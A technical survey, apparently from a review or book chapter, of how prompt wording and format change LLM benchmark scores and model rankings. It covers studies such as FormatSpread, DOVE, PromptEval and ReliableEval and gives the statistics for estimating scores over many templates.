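FormatSpread's largest ranges are now weaker evidence about what models can do, because a change of scoring rule could reverse which of two formats did better. Hua and colleagues ran their own experiments instead of rescoring FormatSpread's replies, so their results don't show how much of those ranges would remain if a judge scored the replies. The ranges still apply for anyone who uses the same scoring rules. Similar caution applies to the drops that Sun and colleagues measured by option ranking and Suzuki and colleagues by exact match.

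But option ranking can also be stable. For Gemma 2 9B, Seleznyov and colleagues found far less spread with option ranking than with generated text, the opposite of Hua and colleagues' result. The two studies used different tasks and prompts. Seleznyov and colleagues included two solved examples, which make a bare answer the natural continuation, while many of Hua and colleagues' templates asked for a sentence. Option ranking seems to work well when the template leads directly to the answer and badly when it calls for something else first.

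Other results don't depend on the scoring method. Aissi and colleagues' agents succeeded less often with a reworded prompt because they took worse actions. And when GPT-4 stopped before writing any code for problems in JSON, a better scorer couldn't have marked the answer correct.

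## Surveys of many models and templates

People often use a benchmark to choose between models, so the ranking can matter more to them than the scores. Sclar and colleagues showed that changing the format can reverse the order of two models, and Hua and colleagues found that the ranking of a few models held up better when a model judge did the scoring. Larger surveys suggest that changing the wording usually preserves the order of models far apart in accuracy but often changes the order of models a few points apart.

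### Twenty models on paraphrased instructions

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks and collected more than 6.5 million results. Sixteen were open instruction-tuned models from 11 families. The other four were OpenAI models, tested on a smaller scale because of the cost. Ten tasks came from LMentry (for example, writing a word without a given letter), 15 from BIG-bench Hard and 14 from BIG-bench Lite.

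For the first two benchmarks, GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the templates in three ways. It rephrased an existing instruction, described the task step by step and then wrote instructions for it, or followed this second method in three separate calls. One member of the team read all the results and rejected 10% for LMentry and about 16% for BIG-bench Hard. The paper reports that this left about 240 templates per LMentry task and 175 per BIG-bench Hard task, but these figures match the counts before filtering. The counts in its table work out to about 219 and 147 after filtering. For BIG-bench Lite, the researchers used 7 to 12 instructions per task from those that Sun and colleagues had collected from students.

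To measure how well the templates agreed on the order of the models, they used Kendall's $W$. For $m$ templates and $n$ models,

$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)},\qquad S=\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over all templates and $\bar R$ is the mean of these sums. $W$ is 1 if every template gives the same order, and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. The invented models X, Y and Z from the first section have rank sums of 7, 6 and 11 over four templates, so $W$ is 0.44. Without ties, the mean rank correlation over all pairs of templates is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, which gives 0.25 here, as before. With a hundred or more templates, the two measures are nearly equal.

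| Benchmark | Templates per task | Lowest $W$ | Median $W$ | Highest $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMentry | about 219 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard | about 147 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 7–12 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

A single template therefore predicts the ranking of the models poorly on LMentry and fairly well on most BIG-bench Hard tasks. In extreme cases, changing the template moved T0++ from first to ninth of 11 models on one BIG-bench Hard task, and moved the two Alpaca models from among the best to last on an LMentry task. On 15 of the 25 tasks with generated templates, at least one pair of templates ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. But 219 templates make almost 24,000 pairs, so the worst pair is very rare.

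### How much of the disagreement comes from scoring

Mizrahi and colleagues scored BIG-bench replies by exact match and LMentry replies with the benchmark's own script. On an LMentry task that asks which of two words rhymes with a third, Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 74% with its best template but averaged 17% across templates. Guessing between the two words would give 50%, so not knowing the rhyme can't explain the average. The model must often have replied with something other than the two words, such as a third word or text the script couldn't parse.

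The higher agreement on BIG-bench Hard fits this explanation. The models had done too badly on those tasks for a useful comparison, so the researchers added an example of the answer format to every template and kept only the 11 largest models. Either change could have made the rankings more stable, as could the difference in tasks.

Single edits affected some models far more than others. Adding "Q:" to an LMentry instruction lowered the average score by 56 points for MPT-7B and 61 points for Minotaur-15B, but barely changed it for either Alpaca model. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-Large's average score by 28 points and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46. Edits that helped one model and hurt another could easily change their ranking.

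The researchers say they tested each template on 100 random items, but the accuracies they report for writing a word without a given letter are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that this task had only 26 items, one for each letter of the alphabet. Each item would then change accuracy by almost four percentage points, so many of the smaller differences on this task could be noise. Falcon-7B's fall from 81% to 19% when "contain" was changed to "have" is still too large to be noise.

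### Scores for different users

Mizrahi and colleagues propose different summaries for different purposes. A company that will put every request into one fixed template should compare models by their maximum score, since it can search for the best template for each. It should then check that template on fresh items, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. A developer presenting a new model should report the average over templates. For a chatbot whose users write their own prompts, the researchers suggest a combined score:

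$$\text{CPS}=\text{max}\times\big(1-(\text{max}-\text{average})\big)$$

Falcon-7B-Instruct's 74% maximum and 17% average on the rhyming task give a combined score of 0.74 × 0.43, or about 32%. A model that scored 60% under every template would get a combined score of 60%. The combined score penalizes inconsistency, but it isn't the accuracy any user would experience. The plain average estimates that accuracy more directly if the templates resemble what users write.

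On most tasks, the three models that did best with the original instructions were not the same three that had the best average or maximum scores across templates. In LMentry, LLaMA-based models matched T5-based ones on maximum scores but had lower averages, because they got almost no correct answers with many of the templates.

The OpenAI models also tended to do better with the original instructions, scoring above their estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest of the four models, the difference averaged 21 points. A benchmark's published template may therefore be easier for models than a typical paraphrase of it.

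### Leaderboards that disagree

In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper, although both used MMLU. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the software. The leaderboard used LM Evaluation Harness, while Meta had adapted code from MMLU's developers. Hugging Face ran eight models through both programs and through HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite. These are the accuracies in percent:

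| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B ranked first under the Harness and third under the other two. The rank correlation between the Harness and the original code is still 0.79, because the strong models stayed above the weak ones. The correlation over a whole leaderboard can therefore be high even when the order changes at the top, where most readers look.

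The prompts differed only slightly. Compared with the original, the Harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices", while HELM added "Question:". The scoring rules differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, HELM checked the letter that the model generated, and the Harness compared the probabilities of each letter followed by the full text of its option. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of prompts and scoring, but the scoring rule is the more likely cause of the Harness's different results. Developers later changed the Harness to match the original code.

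Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), found that leaderboard positions on popular multiple-choice benchmarks were highly sensitive to small changes, such as the order of the answer options. They warn that choosing a model by its published rank can be a serious mistake. One remedy is for a single organization to rerun every model in the same way. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) did this with simple standardized prompts, and published every prompt and prediction. This makes the scores comparable and easy to check, but the models' ranking could still depend on the shared template.

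Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that the scores developers report on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs, even though popular evaluation programs use different prompts and randomness settings for the benchmark.

### Thousands of variants of each question

In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) released about 250 million outputs from five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and made 6,552 prompts for each question by combining 13 phrasings, 6 styles of option label, 7 separators, 6 option orders and either zero or five solved examples. To score a reply, a program picks the answer option closest to it in meaning, which avoids some of the failures of exact matching.

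OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99%, but one of the six option orders puts the correct answer first in every question. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% with that order and 0% with any order that never puts the correct answer first. The range may therefore mostly reflect a preference for one answer position, which a benchmark with shuffled answers would partly average out.

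Averaging over all other choices shows the effect of one choice more clearly. Averaged this way, Mistral-7B's scores differed by 8 points between the best and worst phrasings. Greek letters were the best labels for an OLMo model but only the third-best for Mistral. Adding solved examples to the prompt consistently narrowed the range of scores, but the range still exceeded 20 points on the datasets the paper charts.

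Habba and colleagues also compared ways of finding a good prompt from a limited number of results. Choosing the best value for each component separately, such as the label or separator, worked better than taking the best complete prompt seen so far. This seems to conflict with FormatSpread, where single edits had unpredictable effects, but the two results can both be true if a component has a small average effect that is visible only over many prompts. The practical gain is less certain because the method also appears to choose the order of the answer options, and putting the correct answer first requires knowing it.

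### When scores fall but the order holds

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi and colleagues kept the template fixed and reworded the questions. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, then tested 34 models on the paraphrases. Scores fell significantly, but the order of the models remained fairly stable. They conclude that benchmarks can be used to compare models reasonably well but overstate the models' accuracy.

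A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose model A leads model B by $g$ points on average, and their scores vary independently and normally across wordings, with standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$. The probability that B scores higher with a given wording is

$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{-g}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 2 points, a one-point lead reverses 36% of the time, a five-point lead 4% of the time and a ten-point lead almost never. A drop that affects both models equally has no effect on $P$.

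The 34 models had average accuracies from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were far apart. Six of them averaged 24%, with almost identical scores on each benchmark. They probably chose the same option number nearly every time, and rewording the questions would hardly change that. The five best models averaged 83% to 87%, each about a point from the next, and could have swapped ranks without much effect on the overall correlation.

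Scores may have fallen because models had seen the original questions in training. Navarro Carranza's *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* suggests this as a reason why two 7-billion-parameter models did worse on paraphrased ARC questions. Some paraphrases may also have made the questions harder. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments naturally when paraphrasing, but HellaSwag requires the tested model to choose how a passage continues. If the paraphrase already continues the passage, the correct ending may no longer fit.

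*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found less stable rankings, as changes to either words or sentence structure altered the order of the models on complex tasks. Changing words lowered scores for nearly all models and tasks, while changing sentence structure had mixed effects and sometimes raised scores.

### Opinions and medical questions

Some researchers give language models political and social surveys and treat the answers as the models' values. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three such surveys with three benchmarks that have correct answers, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They measured consistency as the share of prompt variants that gave a question's most common answer:

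| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Answers to opinion questions were less consistent under every kind of change. Kamal and colleagues reasonably conclude that one answer to a survey question shouldn't count as a model's stable belief.

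The figures for option order look too low. A model's accuracy across variants of a question can't exceed the share of variants on which it gives its most common answer, so its average accuracy on the reordered factual questions would be at most 48.5%. Hua and colleagues' small models from the same four families scored 82% to 91% on ARC-Challenge. The paper doesn't give the sizes of its models, so they may have been much weaker. Or the program may have compared letters instead of the options they stood for, so that a model looked inconsistent when it chose the same correct option in a new position. Without the option-order row, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, a smaller difference in the same direction.

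The evidence on medical questions is weaker. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested five older models on about 100 questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam benchmark. In the conclusion, Alkaeed reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when the sentence structure changed. But these numbers match the table's "response rate", defined as the share of valid responses, so they don't show how often rewording changed a diagnosis. The three models trained on medical text had no clear advantage in response rate.

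### Whether larger or newer models are steadier

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* offers the broadest comparison by size. For 50 open models, the 2026 study measured how far a minor change of template altered the effects of word combinations on the probability of the correct answer. For example, "green" and "hand" together can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. For each important combination $S$, with effects $I_S$ and $I'_S$ under the two templates, the change is

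$$\frac{|I_S-I'_S|}{(|I_S|+|I'_S|)/2}$$

The measure is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2 if it disappears or changes sign. Model averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Within a model series, larger models generally had lower values, and almost all tuned models had lower values than their base models. One solved example in the prompt gave most of the improvement that came from adding examples.

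No model family was consistently best, and even the lowest average was high on this scale. Most of the important effects changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same, but models with lower values tended to give more consistent answers.

In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) wrote 550 prompts that differed in grammar or in single words, and compared two sizes of Meta's OPT models with their tuned versions, OPT-IML. Changing "must" to "might" in prompts for classifying film reviews lowered the average accuracy of the 1.3-billion-parameter base model from 85.6% to 77.2%, and that of the 30-billion-parameter base model from 82.9% to 66.0%. Both tuned models stayed between 92% and 93%, but they had trained on this dataset. On another set of film reviews in its training data, the larger tuned model's accuracy still varied with tense, averaging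 about 90% with prompts in the present tense and 96% with prompts in the past or future tense.

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports how much random changes to the prompt lowered accuracy across ARC-Easy, MMLU and a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Among the commercial models, GPT-5-nano lost 6.9% and a Gemini model lost 22.3%. Among the small open models, Gemma-2-2B lost 35.7%, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 12.6%, less than the Gemini model. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, lost 10%, which was not statistically significant and may be another floor effect.

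Size therefore helps predict how sensitive a model is to the template within one model series, but it is unreliable for comparing models from different series. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* also found no consistent benefit from size. Seleznyov and colleagues' two large models had much smaller score ranges than their small ones, but differed from them in more than size. No survey here isolates the effect of a model's release date, and newer models may seem less sensitive because they score close to the maximum on old benchmarks. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) found that even top-performing models of the time were still sensitive to prompt changes that preserved the meaning.

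### What model-written paraphrases represent

Most of these surveys need thousands of paraphrases, which a language model can write cheaply, but some will be wrong. For example, Alkaeed gives "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation", which is the act of listening with a stethoscope. Such errors matter most when each question has its own paraphrases, because a changed meaning can change the correct answer.

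Faulty templates matter less when the paraphrases are instructions for a whole task. Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing the faulty templates barely changed the rankings, except on one task where the scoring script had an error. They suggest that manual checking may be unnecessary. That applies to their summaries over many templates, where a few bad ones have little influence. But a range or a maximum depends on the extreme templates, and a faulty instruction could easily score lowest.

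A larger problem is that the paraphrases may all resemble one another, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them from existing instructions and probably kept the same structure and level of detail. The students' instructions for BIG-bench Lite also produced different rankings, so the disagreement between templates isn't limited to machine-written text. But the students wrote those instructions for an experiment rather than for their own everyday use.

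The choice of paraphrasing model can also favor some of the models under test. Lunardi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write the paraphrases and included it among their 34 models. Its own phrasing may be easier for it than for the other models. Using several paraphrasing models would help check this.

These surveys also give each paraphrase equal weight, regardless of how many people would write it, so their averages describe performance over the templates the researchers generated. To estimate what users will experience, an evaluator would need a sample of real prompts, or at least data on how often people use each kind of wording.

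## Estimating a score over many templates

Running every model on every template takes millions of model runs, more than most evaluators can manage. They can instead use a sample of templates and treat the choice of template as a source of sampling error, as pollsters do with their choice of respondents. The benchmark score then estimates the model's average score over all the templates the evaluator might have used, and its error depends on the number of templates as well as the number of items.

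### Template error and item error

The probability that a model answers item $i$ correctly under template $t$ is the sum of four parts:

$$p_{it}=\mu+a_t+b_i+c_{it}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average accuracy over all templates and items, $a_t$ is the effect of the template and $b_i$ is the effect of the item. The interaction $c_{it}$ is how much this template helps or harms accuracy on this item beyond those two effects. Suppose a model averages 70%, the Dashed template adds 3 points and one item is 25 points easier than average. Without an interaction, the model would have a 98% chance of answering that item correctly under Dashed. If the actual chance is 90%, the interaction is −8 points.

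Leaving out the interaction, a score from $N$ items under each of $T$ templates has the standard error

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{N}+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{T}}$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the template effects. The first term agrees with the variance formula in *Beyond the Singular* (2025) when the model answers each item once. With 1,000 items at 70% accuracy, it gives an error of 1.45 points. If the template standard deviation is 3 points, the error of a one-template score is $\sqrt{1.45^2+3^2}$, or about 3.3 points. Averaging ten templates reduces it to about 1.7.

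| Design | Model runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one template | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 2,000 items, one template | 2,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 items, ten templates for every item | 10,000 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 items split at random among 100 templates | 1,000 | 1.5 |

Doubling the number of items hardly helps, because most of the error comes from the template. The last design takes no more compute than an ordinary benchmark run and gives the most precise mean. However, it tests each template on only ten items, which is too few to show how the templates differ.

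These figures assume that the evaluator draws the templates at random from the population of interest. The ten-template figure also assumes that all templates use the same items and that there is no interaction between templates and items. If half of the item variance were really interaction, the error with ten templates would be 1.4 points instead of 1.7, because averaging over templates also reduces the error from interaction.

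The template standard deviation of 3 points is only an example. Gemma 2's standard deviation on ARC-Challenge was 0.5 points when a model judged its answers, so extra templates would barely have made its average more precise. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also finds that prompts contribute little variance compared with other sources. But it samples only three prompting strategies, which is too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. With three normally distributed values, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to six times the estimate.

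When two models share a template, any effect that is the same for both cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the extent to which the template suits one model better than the other. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) analyzes the equivalent problem for model judges, some of which favor particular models. Only adding judges reduces this error, however many items are used. The same algebra applies to templates. If this model-specific effect has a standard deviation of 2 points, the smallest difference an evaluator could reliably detect with one template is about $1.96\sqrt{2\times 2^2}$, or 5.5 points, even with unlimited items. With ten templates, it is 1.8 points.

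### Why ranges from different studies don't compare

The expected range of scores grows with the number of templates, even if the model's sensitivity stays the same. For normally distributed scores, it is about 3.1 standard deviations with 10 templates and 5.0 with 100. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the expected range is therefore about 9 points with 10 templates and 15 with 100.

In a real example from *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 paraphrase typical chatbot requests ten times each, then checked and corrected the paraphrases by hand. A judge compared each of the tested model's replies with one from GPT-4 Turbo and estimated the probability that the tested model's was better. The table shows how, for Llama-2-70B-chat, the average gap between the best and worst versions of a request grew with the number of versions.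 The last column is extrapolated from the gap with two versions, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Versions of each request | Measured gap (points) | Expected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.3 | – |
| 3 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 44.6 |

The range grows with the number of templates almost exactly as sampling theory predicts. Dividing a range by the number of standard deviations a normal sample of that size is expected to span makes studies roughly comparable. Sclar and colleagues reported a median range of 7.5 points with ten formats and, using Thompson sampling, 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B with 320 formats. These ranges correspond to standard deviations of about 2.4 and 3 points, so much of the apparent difference could come from the number of formats. The conversion is only approximate, because a few templates on which a model scores very poorly can make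 the range far wider than it would be under a normal distribution.

### Estimating a hundred templates at the cost of two

Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates a model's score on every template in a large set from a small fraction of the answers. It uses a model from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_t-\beta_i)}}$$

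Here $\theta_t$ measures how well template $t$ works for the language model, and $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$. If $\theta_t = 1.2$ and $\beta_i = 0.2$, the chance of a correct answer is 73%. For a harder item with $\beta_i = 1.2$, it is 50%.

PromptEval chooses which template-item pairs to run by repeatedly taking a template with the fewest runs so far and pairing it with one of the least-used items not yet paired with it. It then fits $\theta$ and $\beta$ to the results by logistic regression. Most versions predict $\theta$ from features of the template, such as its punctuation or a numerical representation of its text, so that results on one template also inform the estimates for similar templates.

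Next, the program estimates the template's score by combining the observed answers with predictions for the rest. Suppose a template has been run on 20 of 200 items, with 15 correct, and the fitted model predicts 68% accuracy on the other 180. The estimate is (15 + 122.4)/200, or 68.7%, compared with a raw average of 75% on the 20 observed items. Sorting the estimates for all the templates gives the median and other percentiles.

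Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on MMLU, using 15 open models and 100 templates, and on the results Mizrahi and colleagues had collected for BIG-bench Hard and LMentry. MMLU has about 250 questions per subject, so a budget of two ordinary runs allows only about five questions per template. A raw average over five questions has a standard error of about 20 points, so most of the differences between templates would be noise. PromptEval did much better than raw averages on all three benchmarks. It estimated the median accurately from 200 answers per task, about 1% of the total on BIG-bench Hard, but usually needed more for the highest and lowest percentiles. Its advantage shrank when the researchers used a fifth as many templates.

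The model has no interaction term, so it predicts that a template with a higher $\theta$ is better for every item. This may matter little for average scores, but PromptEval can't identify the items on which a generally good template hurts performance. Lior and colleagues also object that its right-or-wrong scoring limits its use for generated text. Polo and colleagues suggest using a cutoff to turn graded scores into right or wrong, as they did in an experiment with 100 prompts for a model judge. The ranking of four chatbots changed under 36% of those prompts.

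On MMLU, the range of a model's scores over the 100 templates averaged around 10 points within a subject for most models, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 2 points. When scores were averaged over all 57 subjects, the ranges were relatively small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first on every template. A template that suits a model in one subject may not suit it in another, so some of the effects cancel out.

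### How many templates are enough

ReliableEval, the method of Lior and colleagues, estimates how many prompt versions an evaluator needs. The evaluator sets an acceptable error and a probability of staying within it, for which they propose one percentage point and 90%. A reference model then answers the benchmark under 100 random versions, and the evaluator uses its mean score as an estimate of the true mean. The evaluator draws subsets of 1, 2, 3 or more of these versions and records how far each subset's mean is from the mean of all 100. The required number is the smallest subset size for which 95% of these deviations are within one point. The definition sets a similar requirement for the variance. The evaluator then runs all the models on that many randomly chosen versions.

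For normally distributed means, the required number is approximately

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation across versions and $\epsilon$ the acceptable error. A standard deviation of 1.5 points requires about 9 versions, and 3 points requires about 35. ReliableEval's answer would be lower, because its subsets come from the same 100 versions that define the "true" mean, and the deviation is zero by construction once a subset includes all 100. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the procedure would give about 26 instead of 35. With 7 points, it would give about 66, although the formula requires almost 190.

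Lior and colleagues found such large values when they tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA. On each benchmark, one model had a standard deviation of 5.6 to 7.1 points, and the others had at most 3.2. A number of templates that is enough for the reference model can therefore be far too small for another. The small Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper limit for Llama-3.3-70B, but it may not do so for models from other families.

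These standard deviations also reflect factors other than wording. According to Lior and colleagues' appendix, the versions of MMLU and GPQA questions differed in the order of the answer options, and GPT-4o ran at a setting that makes its replies vary. On SimpleQA, each version used a different random sample of 1,000 from about 4,000 questions. At 40% accuracy, this sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

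### Averages, percentiles and worst cases

Mizrahi and colleagues matched the average and the maximum to different users. Percentiles extend this, and Polo and colleagues suggest interpretations for three of them:

| Summary over templates | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Mean | Accuracy with a randomly chosen template |
| Median | Accuracy with a typical template |
| 95th percentile | What an expert prompt writer could achieve |
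| 5th percentile | What a user unfamiliar with prompt writing might get |
| Maximum or minimum | The best or worst template among those tried |

Unlike the maximum and minimum, percentiles don't keep moving outward as the evaluator adds templates, so they are easier to compare between studies.

A worst-case score also depends on whether the evaluator looks for the worst template overall or the worst wording of each item. Cao and colleagues took the lowest score for each request and then averaged those scores. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 32.2% on the original requests and averaged 29.2% over all eleven versions. It scored 9.4% with the worst wording of each request and 54.9% with the best. No user would meet the worst wording of every request, so 9.4% is a lower limit on performance with these wordings rather than a prediction of what a user would experience. Taking the lowest of eleven scores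 also favors scores that are low by chance, because of variation in the model's reply or the judge's verdict.

Cao and colleagues could hardly predict which wording of a request would perform worst. Even Llama models of different sizes rarely shared the same worst wordings, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state did little better than chance. When shown the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would produce the better reply, models chose correctly 50 to 59% of the time. A template ensemble, which gives one reply for all versions of a request, raised the 70B model's worst-case score from 9.4% to 31.4% but lowered the 13B model's average from 24.0% to 17.3%.

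Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, look at the whole distribution between these extremes. They define a question's accessibility, $A_q$, as the share of equivalent wordings under which the model answers it correctly. With $k$ random wordings, the chances of succeeding at least once and of succeeding every time, averaged over questions, are

$$\text{Access@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-A_q)^k\big],\qquad \text{Reliable@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[A_q^k\big]$$

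Suppose one model always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and always fails on the rest, while another has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly under each wording. Both average 60%. The consistent model also gets 60% of questions right on at least one of five wordings (Access@5) and 60% right on all five (Reliable@5), while the other model gets 99% and 8%. The inconsistent model is better if a program can check each answer and try again, but the consistent one is better if mistakes would go unnoticed.

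Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most two points. In 53% of the pairs, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders. Some reversals are expected because with $k=2$ the two measures always add up to twice the average, so if two models have equal averages, a lead on one measure means an equal deficit on the other. A more informative result is that both differences exceeded two points in 11 pairs. In the largest case, on MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B led LLaMA-3.1 8B by 10.0 points on Reliable@5 and trailed by 9.3 on Access@5, although their averages were within 0.1 points.

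The experiments also tested whether random variation in the replies could explain the results. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers switched between correct and incorrect more often when the question was reworded than when the same wording was repeated. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% with rewording and 6.6% with repetition. The experiments kept the task instructions fixed, so they don't show how much changing the template would affect the results.

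### How stable the choice of a best template is

A company that will use only one template has less need for an average, but it must find a good template from limited data. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 prompts on three small models, using random samples of 50, 100 or 200 questions from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They drew five samples of each size, found the prompt that came first most often, and counted its wins.

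The leading prompt ranked first on between one and four of the five samples, depending on the model, benchmark and sample size. Larger samples made the overall rankings more similar but did not reliably show which prompt was best. For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K with 200 questions, the average rank correlation between samples was 0.91, yet three different prompts ranked first, none of them on more than two samples.

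This instability may do little harm. Du and colleagues found that clearly bad prompts stayed near the bottom and that most changes occurred among prompts with similar scores, where choosing the wrong one lowers performance only slightly. Trusting the top prompt's measured score is a bigger risk. If 20 equally good prompts each have an independent measurement error of 2 points, the top-scoring one will appear about 3.7 points better than it is, on average.

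Du and colleagues suggest penalizing prompts whose scores vary, by choosing the highest value of

$$\bar{s}-z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is a prompt's mean score over $K$ samples, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $z$ the strength of the penalty. They report that on GSM8K this always matched or improved on choosing by the mean, but their own table is mixed. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on a sample left out of the selection rose from 22.8% to 31.2% with 50 questions per sample, but fell from 29.4% to 27.4% with 100.

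Their method penalizes variation between samples of questions, so a prompt can avoid the penalty and still be fragile to rewording. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* addresses rewording with a search that gives equal weight to accuracy and to how rarely paraphrasing the prompt changes the model's answer. This made answers more stable, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy.

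### Which templates to sample

All these estimates depend on a population of templates that someone has to define. Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is now choosing the set of templates instead of choosing a single template. Lior and colleagues treat every wording that preserves the meaning as equally likely, as the large surveys did.

The choice can matter more than the sampling error. The invented model Z from the first section averaged 59% over four templates because it scored 44% with Reworded and about 64% with each of the others. If only one user in fifty wrote prompts like Reworded, and the rest were split equally among the other three templates, the average would be 63.6%. Adding more templates from the original population would give a more precise estimate of the 59% average, not of the 63.6% average for these users.

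*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) proposes that prompt variants must keep the same task, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, so that they all measure the same thing. This would rule out comparing a template that asks for a letter with one that asks for a sentence, as many of the experiments on template sensitivity did. Restricting the templates in this way measures the effect of wording more cleanly, but a broader set may better represent what happens when different laboratories or customers set up the same test.

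Templates from one source also give less information than the same number of independent templates. Suppose a language model writes ten paraphrases of each of ten instructions, and the template effects within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 templates then estimate the mean about as precisely as 18 independent ones. Writing more original instructions would improve the estimate more than generating more paraphrases of the existing ones.

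For a product with one fixed template, the population is that template. For a chatbot, the population is what users write, and Faghih and colleagues suggest approximating it by weighting wordings by their observed frequency. A public benchmark has no obvious population, so evaluators can only publish their templates and explain how they chose them.

### Reporting the error, and comparing a score with a limit

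Recent recommendations differ mainly in how much of the score distribution evaluators should report. Lior and colleagues recommend a chart showing the median and interquartile range over prompt versions. Faghih and colleagues recommend adding the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every wording and the share it answers correctly under at least one. They found that testing two wordings on half of the questions, which takes about as much computation as one ordinary run, usually estimated average accuracy across wordings about as precisely as an ordinary run estimates accuracy. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* distinguishes errors that shrink with averaging from the effects of fixed choices, such as the scoring method. Running more templates with the same scorer can't show how another scorer would change the result,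 so evaluators should report how much the result depends on that choice.

Most published work falls well short of this. A review of 445 benchmark articles found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results (cited in Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026, *EvalSafetyGap*).

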